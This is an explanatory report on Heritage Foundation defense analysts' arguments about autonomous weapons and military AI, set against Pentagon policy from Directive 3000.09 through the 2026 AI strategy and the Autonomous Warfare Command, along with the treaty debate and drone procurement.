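# Heritage Foundation views on Pentagon and military adoption of artificial intelligence

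## Heritage's defense analysts and the Pentagon policies they respond to

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, has written policy proposals for Congress and Republican administrations since 1973. It organized Project 2025, the best-known plan for a second Trump presidency. Its defense analysts have published on robots, drones and artificial intelligence (AI) in war since at least 2014. They argue that existing law can govern autonomous weapons without a ban, that the Pentagon buys new technology too slowly, and that a possible war with China makes delay dangerous. Pentagon policy changed considerably over the same period, and fastest in 2026.

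### The institution and its authors

Heritage houses its foreign policy and defense research in the Kathryn and Shelby Cullom Davis Institute for National Security and Foreign Policy. The institute's Douglas and Sarah Allison Center for National Security (the Allison Center) publishes most of the current defense work.

Five Heritage authors are relevant to this subject. James Carafano, a retired Army officer and historian, led the Davis Institute for about a decade and later became a senior counselor to Heritage's president. Steven Groves, a lawyer, argued against the campaign to ban autonomous weapons. Thomas Callender, a former submarine officer, covered naval and other defense programs. Mike Jernigan has written on military AI. Robert Greenway served on the National Security Council staff in Trump's first term and directed the Allison Center when Heritage published TIDALWAVE, its simulation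 of a US–China war, in January 2026. Analysts move between Heritage, government and other employers, so these titles may not be current as of December 2026.

These analysts wrote commentaries, Backgrounders and Special Reports. A signed commentary is an opinion article, often published first in a newspaper, that makes a single argument with few or no notes. A Backgrounder is a numbered, footnoted policy paper for congressional staff and officials that usually ends in recommendations. Special Reports are the longest of the three and often have several authors. TIDALWAVE is one, and so is a 2023 plan for countering China that Carafano co-edited. A Special Report takes more institutional effort than a commentary, but its claims are not necessarily better supported, because Heritage edits all three formats itself and none goes through the outside peer review of an academic journal.

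Heritage's analysts speak for their institution more than analysts at most think tanks do, because its "one voice" policy bars staff from publicly contradicting positions it has settled. Its Backgrounders nonetheless carry a disclaimer that the contents do not necessarily reflect Heritage's views. A signed article is therefore good evidence of what Heritage was willing to publish at the time, but weaker evidence of a standing commitment, especially when the article is a decade old and its author has left. Heritage does speak as an institution in some texts. In the unsigned foreword to TIDALWAVE, the Heritage Foundation (2026) writes throughout as "we" and offers as "our judgment" that Chinese aggression against US partners could warrant the use of force.

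The same foreword draws on an older Heritage publication, the *Index of U.S. Military Strength*, a recurring assessment that grades each armed service on its size, equipment and readiness against the demands of fighting two major wars at about the same time. The Heritage Foundation cites the 2024 edition, which Dakota Wood edited, for the conclusion that US forces lack the capability and capacity to be confident of deterring an enemy or winning.

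### Degrees of autonomy

Americans who debate autonomous weapons mostly use the Pentagon's definitions, which appear in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

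The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons depends on how narrowly a person has to choose the target. Under the directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. A missile that an operator sends against one tank column is semi-autonomous, but the same missile would be autonomous if sent to find and hit any tank of a given type. In a semi-autonomous weapon, software may still track possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank those the operator has selected and time the shot, as long as a person decides what to attack.

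Writers on the subject also sort weapons by the human's role in the "loop" of finding, choosing and attacking a target. With a human in the loop, a person chooses each target. For example, a soldier locks a Javelin anti-tank missile onto a vehicle before firing, and the missile then steers itself. With a human on the loop, the weapon picks its own targets while a person supervises and can stop it. A ship's crew supervises the Phalanx gun this way when it is in automatic mode, detecting and shooting at incoming missiles. With the human out of the loop, nobody supervises the weapon's choice after launch. The usual example is Israel's Harpy, a drone that circles over an area and dives on any enemy radar it detects.

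The directive classifies a weapon with a human on the loop as an autonomous weapon, of the kind it calls "operator-supervised", though the phrase "on the loop" can suggest the weapon is only partly autonomous. By the directive's definition, the US Navy has had autonomous weapons at sea since about 1980.

Analysts disagree about whether the definitions still fit. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favors updating them over starting again. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, argues for treating the kill chain (the sequence of steps from detecting a target to striking it) as a weapon system in its own right. That would close a gap, because the directive applies only to weapons, and software that recommends targets to a commander may never be part of one.

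### Directive 3000.09

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the first version of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* in November 2012. Its central rule, which the later revision kept almost word for word, is that the Pentagon must design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

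The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official whose job in 2022 was to update the directive, complains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that officials and think tanks often cite a human-in-the-loop requirement that does not exist. Under the 2023 text, reviewers check that a design allows for human judgment "in the envisioned planning and employment processes for the weapon". A commander could plausibly meet that standard in advance, by deciding where, when and against what to release a weapon. Many supporters of a treaty prefer the phrase "meaningful human control", which suggests a stricter standard. It is easy to confuse with the directive's wording, and Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) describes "meaningful human control" as the Pentagon's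 own long-stated preference.

Around the central rule Carter built a review process. Three kinds of weapon could go through the ordinary procedures for approval:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
- human-supervised autonomous weapons that defend a crewed base, ship or vehicle against sudden or massed attack, so long as they do not select people as targets;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic means, such as jamming, against equipment.

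Any other autonomous weapon needed the approval of three senior officials, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, before formal development and again before fielding. In cases of urgent military need, those officials could ask the deputy secretary to waive the review, except for its legal part. The text does not prohibit any category of weapon outright.

Kathleen Hicks, deputy secretary under President Biden, signed the revision in January 2023. It adds an exemption for supervised weapons that protect crewless vehicles and vessels by attacking equipment. It also adds a flowchart showing which weapons need senior review, a working group to help the reviewers, and a requirement that AI in weapons conform to the ethical principles the Pentagon adopted in 2020. One of those principles requires that people be able to switch off a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways. The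 waiver clause no longer excludes the legal review from what can be waived, although other Pentagon directives still govern such reviews.

Few observers saw this as a change of direction. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) gave the official account that the core was unchanged. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) largely agreed, but called the directive an inadequate response to the legal and ethical risks. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association, a group that favors limits on weapons, told Breaking Defense that the clearer procedure seemed meant to give commanders and project managers a green light.

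Testing is probably the heavier burden on a weapons program. Developers must verify hardware and software, try the weapon under realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and test again when the system changes. The Department of Defense defines minimizing failure as reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", so the weapon doesn't have to be perfect. But realistic testing takes time, which makes this part of the directive an obstacle for anyone who wants the Pentagon to move faster.

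On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11. CSIS reports that it gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the 2023 directive and ordered a review every year after that. The memorandum's stated aim was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter to the Pentagon published by his office, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, warned against compressing tests or curtailing human judgment. *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he also asked what protections would cover targeting recommendations from AI. The deadline for the update was September 3, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it.

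NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes provisions in the annual defense bill that would write the directive's requirement for human judgment and some of its testing rules into law. Some of the provisions come from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat. The Pentagon would also have to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress. The bill is no more precise than the directive about what human judgment means, so passing it would make the phrase harder to remove but no clearer.

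### The January 2026 AI strategy

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a six-page memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). Under it, the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, aims to become an "AI-first" fighting force. The memorandum names seven "pace-setting projects", each under a single accountable leader, with a first demonstration due within six months.

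Three of the projects concern fighting. Swarm Forge pairs elite military units with technology companies to find and test new ways of using AI in combat. Agent Network develops AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) for managing battles and supporting decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Ender's Foundry is for AI-enabled simulation. Two other projects concern intelligence. Open Arsenal is supposed to turn technical intelligence into weapons in hours instead of years, and Project Grant deals with deterrence. The last two projects give the Pentagon's three million staff access to commercial AI models and build agents for its office work.

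Agent Network may fall into the gap in Directive 3000.09. An agent that helps plan an attack and gives an officer a list of targets is arguably not a weapon, and because the officer approves the list, the weapons that strike those targets still count as semi-autonomous.

The memo's main idea is that speed decides the contest. Hegseth writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He does not define alignment, which AI researchers use to mean how well a system's behavior matches what people intend. He says the force "must accept" this comparison of risks but offers no evidence for it. To increase speed, the memo orders that vendors must be able to deliver their newest models within 30 days of public release, and the Pentagon is to treat this as a primary criterion when it buys. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" may waive any requirement not set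 by statute. Officials are to remove "blockers" in areas including data sharing, contracting, and testing and certification.

The contract rule has caused the most trouble. Hegseth gave the Pentagon's acquisition chief 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. AI companies normally attach usage policies to their models, and some of those policies prohibit lawful military uses. Under the new clause, vendors cannot add limits beyond those in the law. The AI company Anthropic refused such terms, and the Pentagon responded with coercive measures, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

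The strategy memo does not mention the human-judgment rule or Directive 3000.09, so it does not support the assertion in Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) that the strategy "apparently removed" the requirement. Defense One more accurately observes that the strategy rescinds nothing explicitly and could leave commanders unsure which standard applies. Human Rights Watch still has reason to worry, because Hegseth told the Pentagon's AI office to bring all existing AI policy into line with the memo. The new board's power to grant waivers might also extend to the directive, since it is a policy and not a statute.

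### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth applied the same reasoning to the military's structure on September 30, 2026, when he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in a speech at the Marine base in Quantico, Virginia. A four-star officer would lead the command, which would build and supply autonomous and robotic systems for all the services. According to The Express Tribune's *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026), a Reuters report, the military now has 11 combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations in a region or a field such as space, and it last added one in 2019. Hegseth based his case largely on cost, arguing that large numbers of cheap drones can wear down an enemy whose defenses are more expensive than the drones.

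The command would have unusual powers for a headquarters of its type. *Pete Hegseth's Military of the Future* (Turse, 2026) reports that it would get its own budget, staff, career paths and authority to buy equipment, and that Hegseth suggested testing weapons on the battlefield where feasible. Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, told Turse that the purpose was to cut out oversight that autonomous systems badly need. Hegseth would say the purpose was to remove delay. Battlefield testing raises a problem under Directive 3000.09 because a trial in combat is both a test and operational use. The directive requires senior review before "fielding", meaning operational use as distinct from tests and experiments.

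The Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet. A team called Project Agincourt has until October 1, 2027 to bring it to initial operation. Owen West leads the team, having taken leave as director of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology. Vincent (2026) obtained a November 30 memo, described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, that sets deadlines of the end of December for talks with Congress on the command's powers and January 7 for a nominee for commander. The command is separate from the regional unit of almost the same name that U.S. Southern Command announced in April in *SOUTHCOM establishes Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). Vincent notes that a new combatant command requires legislation, but West and his deputy wrote that if Congress does not provide it, the defense secretary can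 delegate the authorities he already has.

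## The case against banning autonomous weapons

Between 2014 and 2017, as governments began discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva, three Heritage analysts argued against a ban. James Carafano thought the technology would arrive gradually enough that no ban was needed. Steven Groves argued that existing law was enough, and Thomas Callender argued that a ban would restrain the wrong countries. They disagreed about whether such weapons already existed, and each argument depends partly on the answer.

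### Carafano's four reasons for calm

In the Backgrounder *Autonomous Military Technology*, Carafano (2014) gives four reasons for denying that autonomous weapons create an "immediate crisis" for the laws of war.

Carafano argued that truly autonomous machines, meaning ones that act on their own experience and judgment, will not appear on the battlefield without warning. They would need software that learns and reasons somewhat like a brain, and in 2014 the Pentagon was still exploring this for uses such as autopilots. He also saw little demand for "free-thinking" attack weapons, because a military would want one only where the benefit of removing the human outweighed the risks, and he thought such cases were few. He expected more from machines that lighten an operator's mental load or fetch wounded soldiers under fire.

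He predicted that civilians would live with autonomous machines such as cars long before armies used them widely, so society would have worked out most of the rules by the time the weapons were ready. Finally, he doubted that armed forces would ever face a single yes-or-no choice about autonomy. He expected engineers to add autonomous functions to existing systems over time, with the ability to find and attack specific people probably coming last.

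Carafano asked Congress to hold military programs to feasible, morally acceptable missions and to a realistic view of the technology. He also asked it to fund research, especially on automating equipment the services already had, such as the X-47B, an experimental Navy drone that landed on an aircraft carrier in 2013. Finally, he asked it to review the law, including standards for making and using autonomous systems and rules on who is liable when one fails. He was more cautious here than in the rest of the paper, conceding that these systems have an "ambiguous legal status" and that it may be hard in practice to establish who is responsible for a death.

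For the moral case, Carafano relies on Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Arkin claims that robots could behave more ethically in battle than human soldiers do, not that they could be perfectly ethical. He also claims that programmers could build the laws of war into them. Carafano adds that a machine's faster analysis would help it spare noncombatants, and that if the technology matured it would be unethical not to use it.

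The paper is inconsistent about how close that point is. Carafano writes that it is "already possible to program the laws of war into autonomous systems", and concludes that they pose no new ethical dilemma. He also writes that the technology is "far from mature enough" for the chaos of real battle. Both statements can be true only if programming a rule into a machine doesn't ensure that the machine can apply it. A programmer can forbid attacks on civilians in one line of code, but the weapon still has to recognize a civilian through smoke or in a crowd. Sending a weapon that can't do that into battle does raise a new ethical dilemma, contrary to Carafano's conclusion.

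Later evidence hasn't confirmed Arkin's view. *The Law and LAWS*, from the Lieber Institute, West Point's law-of-war center, describes a symposium where many scientists admitted that they did not yet fully understand how future autonomous weapons would make lawful lethal decisions and did not know how precise the weapons would be. Militaries have used more autonomous and AI-assisted weapons in recent conflicts, but *LAWS Need Laws*, an article in a student law journal, finds it too early to say whether this has reduced accidental civilian deaths.

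Carafano also overstated the safeguards in Pentagon policy. He wrote that the policy reserved lethal force for human operators and required mechanisms to stop machines from targeting people independently, but senior officials could approve weapons that do so.

### Groves on existing law

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose members can add protocols that ban or restrict particular weapons. *The U.S. Should Oppose the U.N.’s Attempt to Ban Autonomous Weapons* (Groves, 2015), which appeared a month before the second round, contains the fullest legal argument Heritage has published on the subject.

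He begins with weapons already in service. Besides the Phalanx gun and the Harpy drone, he lists Brimstone, a British anti-armor missile, and a South Korean sentry gun. He writes that all four may count as autonomous or be easy to modify so that they do. On this view, a ban would take away working weapons.

Groves then discusses two rules in the law of armed conflict, the international law on the use of force in war. The first, distinction, requires attackers to tell military targets from civilians and attack only military targets. It also protects enemy soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. Human Rights Watch had argued in 2012 that machines could not follow this rule. It gave the example of a frightened mother running toward a soldier while her children played with toy guns. A soldier would understand the scene, it argued, but a machine might see two armed people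 and a third charging.

Groves answers that militaries will not send every autonomous weapon into a street like that one. Such a weapon could attack tanks in a remote desert or a warship far from commercial shipping, and it cannot violate the principle of distinction where there are no civilians. He adds that the Brimstone missile compares what its radar detects with a programmed signature, so it strikes armored vehicles and ignores cars and buses.

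Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to its expected military advantage. Groves argues that his opponents would have to show that every possible use of an autonomous weapon causes excessive harm. A weapon that patrols a no-fly zone for enemy aircraft or hunts submarines clearly need not cause such harm. When an enemy places a radar in a civilian neighborhood, he says, lawyers would have to judge each Harpy strike on its facts.

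This reasoning refutes the claim that autonomous weapons are always unlawful, but it gives much weaker support to his recommendation that the United States oppose any protocol that would "ban or regulate" them. A treaty that confined autonomous weapons to places without civilians, or to attacks on military equipment, would permit nearly every example he gives. The Harpy case is also harder than it looks, because a commander has to judge proportionality before knowing exactly what the drone will hit or who will be nearby.

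His evidence from combat is thin. He says forces have used Brimstone and Harpy with no reported violations, but an absence of reports could mean nobody investigated. He also acknowledges in a note that the newer Harpy may keep a human in the loop, in which case its record partly reflects its operators' decisions.

Another note sets aside the question of who is responsible for an unlawful killing. Groves returned to it briefly the next month in a newspaper column, *Will the Obama administration agree to ban 'killer robots'?* (2015). He argued that a robot only executes its program, so the soldier who deploys it makes the life-or-death decision. This identifies someone to hold responsible, but if the soldier could not have foreseen what the weapon would attack, a court might well find no crime, and the victims' families would have no one to blame.

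### What would a ban cover?

Heritage's analysts also argued that nobody could define what to prohibit. In his column, Groves complains that no one can agree on a definition. He is less worried in his longer paper, where he notes that the Pentagon's definition has the elements common to most others. Carafano (2015), in *Don't Kill The Killer-Robots*, reports that Groves called a ban "unworkable" because it is hard to describe what would be banned. In the longer paper, however, Groves uses that word for a ban that would apply whether or not a weapon could obey the law, and for one plan to enforce it.

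The plan came from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of campaigning academics. It would have required militaries to keep tamper-proof records of each use of force, possibly including video of the operator's hands on the controls, and to let an international body download them. Groves is surely right that the US military would refuse. But governments could write a treaty without that system, so his objection applies to only one way of enforcing a ban.

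The more serious problem is that Heritage's authors defined autonomous weapons differently. Groves names some already in service, while Carafano objects to banning weapons that "don't even exist" and Callender says that nobody had fielded a fully autonomous weapon by 2017. *Report on Activities* (Wareham 2016), the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' account of the April 2016 talks, lists 16 states that also said such weapons did not exist. They include the United States, which had Phalanx, and Israel, which makes Harpy, so those governments must have been using a narrower definition than the Pentagon's.

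Heritage's case against a ban draws on conflicting positions about whether autonomous weapons have a track record. Groves's position implies that they do, so a ban would not be preemptive. Carafano and Callender's position implies that there is no record yet, which would mean nobody can cite one to show that the weapons obey the law.

### Groves's advice to diplomats

Groves wanted the US delegation to say openly that it would support neither a ban nor a moratorium. He also wanted it to identify the countries leaning toward a ban, dissuade them, and work with governments committed to developing the weapons responsibly. He repeated this advice during the April 2015 meeting in a short brief, *U.N. Conference Debating a Ban on Autonomous Weapons* (2015), which described the US position as noncommittal.

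Groves was concerned that earlier campaigns would be repeated. Campaigners dissatisfied with the rules on landmines in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons had helped create a separate treaty banning them in 1997, and did the same for cluster munitions in 2008. Human Rights Watch took part in both efforts and was now leading the campaign against autonomous weapons. Groves expected the same groups to set up another forum if the talks in Geneva disappointed them.

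He reportedly later proposed a legal manual for autonomous weapons, but searches did not turn up the text. Others are now doing comparable work. The Lieber Institute expects to work into 2027 on its *Lieber Manual on International Law Applicable to Artificial Intelligence in Warfare*. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, prepared a *Field Manual* (2026) of realistic scenarios on land, at sea and in the air, each with questions about legal compliance.

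### Callender and "Slaughterbots"

In November 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that warns about the dangers of AI, released the short film "Slaughterbots". In it, swarms of palm-sized drones use facial recognition to find and kill chosen people, including US senators and student protesters. The release coincided with the first meeting of a formal expert group in Geneva. Callender (2017) replied the same month in *Why the Effort to Ban "Killer Robots" in Warfare Is Misguided*.

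Callender blames the people who launched the drones in the film. He points out that terrorists have driven trucks into crowds, and no one proposes to ban trucks. He adds that the drones "appeared to display both distinction and proportionality", because they killed only the people their controllers had selected.

This contradicts Callender's own definition of distinction as telling military targets from civilian ones. Senators and student protesters are civilians, so drones that hunt them down violate distinction however accurately they aim. The attacks can't be called proportionate either, because proportionality weighs incidental harm from an attack on a military target, and the film shows no such target. Callender does call the attacks unlawful, and he may have meant only that the drones could tell one person from another. But that would support the film's point that precision which could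 help a lawful army spare civilians would also help a murderer select them.

Callender's other main argument is that a ban would be "symbolic at best", because lawful nations would give up technology they could use to defend their citizens, while rogue states and terrorists would build the weapons anyway from parts already on sale. As stated, the argument would also count against the law of armed conflict, which Callender wants to rely on, since rogue states and terrorists ignore that too. He could reply that obeying the law puts a lawful army at little disadvantage, whereas giving up a whole class of weapon might lose it a war. The disagreement then depends on how much military advantage autonomy brings and whether a treaty would slow its spread.

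Some supporters of a treaty accept part of Callender's point. *The United States should drop its opposition to a killer robot treaty* (Bergstrom, 2019) argues that bans on landmines and cluster munitions created a stigma even though the United States and Russia stayed out. Bergstrom doubts this would work for autonomous weapons, because for some time only the most advanced militaries were likely to use them, and a treaty without those militaries would achieve little. She concludes that Washington should help negotiate a more modest treaty. In 1995 it adopted its own limited ban on blinding lasers and used that policy to broker an international agreement. If she is right, Callender's prediction is partly self-fulfilling, since a ban is most likely to be symbolic if the United States refuses to join.

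Callender proposes existing law and Pentagon policy as a global framework instead of a ban. The policy's standard of human judgment would be hard for other countries to adopt because it is undefined. In a US Army War College monograph, Deveraux (2026) urges the Pentagon to say clearly what such judgment means throughout an attack, and to worry less about what an operator can do after activating the weapon.

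### The case for a ban, and the replies

An argument based on what sensors can't do gets weaker as sensors improve, but several of the campaigners' arguments don't depend on sensors. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control*, by Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic and Human Rights Watch, argues that a machine cannot understand the value of a life or what its loss means, so letting it decide who dies violates the victim's dignity even if it chooses accurately.

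Human Rights Watch also argues that autonomous weapons threaten at least six obligations under human rights law, including the right to life, which permits lethal force only as a last resort to protect life. Heritage always answers by citing the law of armed conflict, but that law does not govern policing or border control in peacetime. In 2018, Human Rights Watch also invoked the Martens Clause, which protects people in war under the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience when no specific treaty applies. The group believes fully autonomous weapons meet neither standard.

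The legal scholar Mary Ellen O'Connell objects to how opponents of a ban reason about security. In *Banning Autonomous Weapons*, she contrasts those who would reinterpret legal norms that slow the race for new weapons with those who think security depends on respecting those norms. Campaigners for a ban also argue that autonomy could set off an arms race and make wars easier to start, because fewer soldiers would be at risk.

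Legal scholars have defended Heritage's conclusion more carefully than Heritage did. In *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Anderson, Reisner and Waxman (2014) called demands for an outright ban misguided and proposed regulating how militaries use the weapons. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (December 2025), the most detailed recent defense, argues that distinction governs attacks rather than weapons, so a machine's limits determine where commanders may use it.

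The article applies this to a hypothetical case in which an enemy headquarters in a city contains soldiers and five to ten civilian workers. The target is important enough to justify up to 20 civilian deaths. A guided bomb would kill everyone inside. A small armed drone would kill all the soldiers and probably three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone for a pistol. The law requires attackers to minimize civilian harm, so the article concludes that a commander with both weapons must use the drone.

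Critics would object that the drone singles out civilians and shoots them, while the bomb kills them incidentally. The article argues that the commander is attacking the headquarters in both cases, and that a bomb can't distinguish between people at all. This argument is better than Groves's desert example because it deals with a place full of civilians. But it depends on the commander knowing the drone's error rate in advance, which the scientists at West Point said they did not know. The article accepts that less predictable weapons would have fewer lawful uses, and that almost every operation includes areas where using an autonomous weapon would almost certainly break the law.

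The case against a ban also includes a reply to the example of the mother and her children. Where fighters wear no uniforms, the machine could hold fire until someone uses a weapon in a threatening way. A child pointing a toy gun would still be a hard case, as it is for soldiers. This reply does not address the argument from dignity. A bomb understands no more than an autonomous weapon does, but a person chose where it would fall. The two sides differ mainly on whether releasing a weapon that picks its own victims counts as the same kind of choice, and better sensors won't resolve that disagreement.

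Conservatives disagree about autonomous weapons. Carafano wrote that the just war tradition, the body of moral thought behind the laws of war, accommodates autonomous technology. *Should a robot decide who dies on the battlefield?* (2026), a column in the conservative Washington Examiner, draws on the same tradition to argue that a human being must make the judgments about civilians and proportionate force. The columnist admits that the United States may lose some military ground through restraint, but still supports UN restrictions and a bipartisan bill in Congress to require meaningful human control.

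Much of the debate has moved away from a total ban. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict (also called international humanitarian law, or IHL), had not joined the calls for a ban when Groves wrote. ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL* (2025) now asks for a treaty that would prohibit unacceptable autonomous weapons and restrict the others. Heritage's arguments hardly address this proposal, because showing that some autonomous weapons are lawful does not justify leaving all of them unrestricted.

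### Weapons and talks since 2014

Carafano was right that autonomy would arrive gradually. Forces in Ukraine have used many increasingly autonomous systems in various roles, according to *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, and most autonomous weapons in use or development still attack equipment such as tanks and missiles. That fits Carafano's guess that machines able to hunt people would come last, though they may come soon. The Washington Examiner column, citing CNBC, says the company Foundation has tested robot soldiers in Ukraine and plans front-line tests with the US military within months.

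His forecast of low demand has proved the least accurate. The Pentagon wants a whole command for autonomous warfare, although most of what it is buying is much simpler than the free-thinking machines he had in mind. His prediction that autonomy would come to civilian life first is wrong if Phalanx counts as autonomous, because it was in service decades before the first driverless taxi. He also hoped that civilian experience with AI would settle the rules for soldiers, but it has not.

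Supporters of a ban can also use the argument that autonomy arrives gradually. If militaries add it one function at a time, no single step may look important enough to stop, which is a reason to agree on limits in advance. ICRC (2026) describes this kind of drift, warning that militaries are loosening the limits on where and against what they use such weapons, just as swarms and AI targeting spread.

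The talks have moved slowly. In April 2016, 94 countries attended and 14 supported a ban, while Australia, the Netherlands and Turkey said existing law was sufficient. Wareham records that the US delegation praised autonomy for its precision and suggested sharing best practices for the legal review of new weapons. By 2019 about two dozen countries backed a ban, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed even a nonbinding declaration, Bergstrom reports. This was close to what Groves had recommended, though there is no evidence that Heritage caused it. The Convention works by consensus, so a few governments can block a treaty.

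Governments have agreed on 11 guiding principles, one result of more than a decade of discussion, according to Puscas (2026) in *Navigating International Humanitarian Law in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*. They have also taken the subject to the UN General Assembly. But in March 2026 the ICRC was still urging them to adopt binding rules, and it is unclear whether meetings later that year brought governments closer to doing so.

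Callender's 2017 commentary is the most recent Heritage text found that argues directly about a ban. Searches found no Heritage statement on the question from 2025 or 2026, though one may exist.

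## What the Pentagon should buy and how fast

Heritage's later writing on military technology is mostly about purchasing. Heritage analysts want the Pentagon to buy more and sooner, but they ask for ships, aircraft, missiles and cheap drones far more often than for AI. One of them doubted that AI would be much use in battle.

### Carafano's doubts about machine learning

In *Why Artificial Intelligence Might Not Win a War*, Carafano (2021) argues that if machine learning stays the dominant form of AI, its usefulness in battle will be "rather limited", perhaps for 25 years. Machine learning finds patterns in large numbers of examples, so it works best with plenty of data and a bounded setting, such as managing traffic based on commuters' past behavior. War is chaotic, and its largest events are too rare to learn from. He calls the September 11 attacks "a data set of one". He allows that a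 dramatically new kind of AI could change this, and he expects many military uses away from the fighting, such as fake videos for propaganda.

The 2026 war with Iran tested this forecast. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study, describes how US forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which picks out possible targets in imagery. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said that computer vision raised the number of targets the military could process from under 100 a day to 1,000. Adding Claude, Anthropic's language model, raised it to 5,000. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. If these figures are right, target processing probably no longer limited the bombing.

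Machine learning was therefore very useful in operations, contrary to Carafano's forecast. His exception for new kinds of AI does not apply, because Claude is a neural network. His reasoning holds up better than his conclusion, since he said machine learning would work on narrow tasks with abundant data, and spotting vehicles and buildings in imagery is such a task.

Maven helped people plan strikes but did not do the fighting. Steckler finds that AI greatly increased the speed and scale of the air campaign, but did not bring strategic success or change how the United States fights. Faster targeting also does not guarantee the right targets. An airstrike on a school in Minab killed more than 175 children and teachers, and was under formal investigation in August 2026. Steckler does not say that AI selected the school.

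Carafano has so far been closer to the truth about AI that does the fighting. Most drones in Ukraine still depend on a human pilot, and Ukraine trained more than 50,000 pilots in 2025. Steckler gives much the same reason as Carafano, with better evidence. The robotaxi company Waymo has over 500,000 hours of driving data from the places where its cars operate, and no military has comparable data for drones flying low over unfamiliar ground. The best object-detection models also perform about 30 percent worse on hardware small enough for a drone. Enemies try to fool these models too, and US Marines once got past an AI camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees.

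These limits may not last 25 years. AI-assisted navigation has already raised the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, according to CSIS figures that Steckler cites. He also thinks capable autonomy is close for larger aircraft, which can carry more sensors and computing power.

### Jernigan on drones

Heritage's most detailed proposals for buying faster concern small drones. *Good News and Bad News About Changed U.S. Military Drone Policy* (Jernigan 2025) reviews the Pentagon policy that followed President Trump's June 2025 order to speed up drone testing and increase domestic production. Most of Jernigan's examples come from the Marine Corps, where he served for 30 years. He hardly mentions AI, though the same purchasing rules would presumably apply to cheap drones that use it.

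Jernigan's first piece of good news is that the Pentagon now treats small drones as consumables, like ammunition. Marines have to account for every machine gun daily, but they don't have to return bullets they have fired. He thinks they will experiment more with drones if they don't get into trouble for crashing one by accident.

The policy also lets colonels buy and test drones, train with them, and decide who may fly them. Previously, a Marine needed separate approvals to buy a drone, test it, and fly it on a base, each from a different headquarters near Washington commanded by a general. By Jernigan's count, a Marine on Okinawa with a good idea had to persuade at least a tenth of the Corps's 61 generals from 7,700 miles away. The Corps has about 600 colonels, and one is probably stationed within a few miles of that Marine.

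Jernigan imagines a colonel who is responsible for more than $200 million of equipment but can't approve a $2,000 drone. The Marines spend nine months collecting approvals for one hour on a range. They break the drone, and the colonel has to explain the loss to a general. Under the new policy, the colonel buys the drone, hears what went wrong and buys another. Jernigan writes that he would have used this authority to test drones for carrying water and fuel to isolated Marines and for dragging explosives into a minefield to clear a path.

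American drones often fail, and the country makes too few of them. Jernigan relies on a New York Times account of a two-day exercise in Alaska, where manufacturers flew their own drones. One came down 80 feet from its target, one failed during takeoff and one hit a mountain. Some drones narrowly missed soldiers, whose anti-drone equipment also performed poorly.

In August 2025 the Pentagon's "Blue List" of approved drones had only 20 models from 14 companies, while one Chinese company, DJI, had 70 percent of world sales. Jernigan concludes that the United States would probably lose a drone war with China because it would have hundreds of drones against millions. But DJI sells commercial drones, so its output is a better guide to what Chinese factories could make in a war than to what the PLA has now.

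Jernigan blames a shortage of tools, molds and skilled workers. His evidence is thin for a claim about a whole economy. He cites only a YouTube video by an engineer who failed to make a simple gadget entirely from American parts, and a 2017 remark by Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook. But Steckler, who has more evidence, also finds that the United States has not yet been able to make drones on a large scale.

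Jernigan addresses his requests to Congress and two departments:

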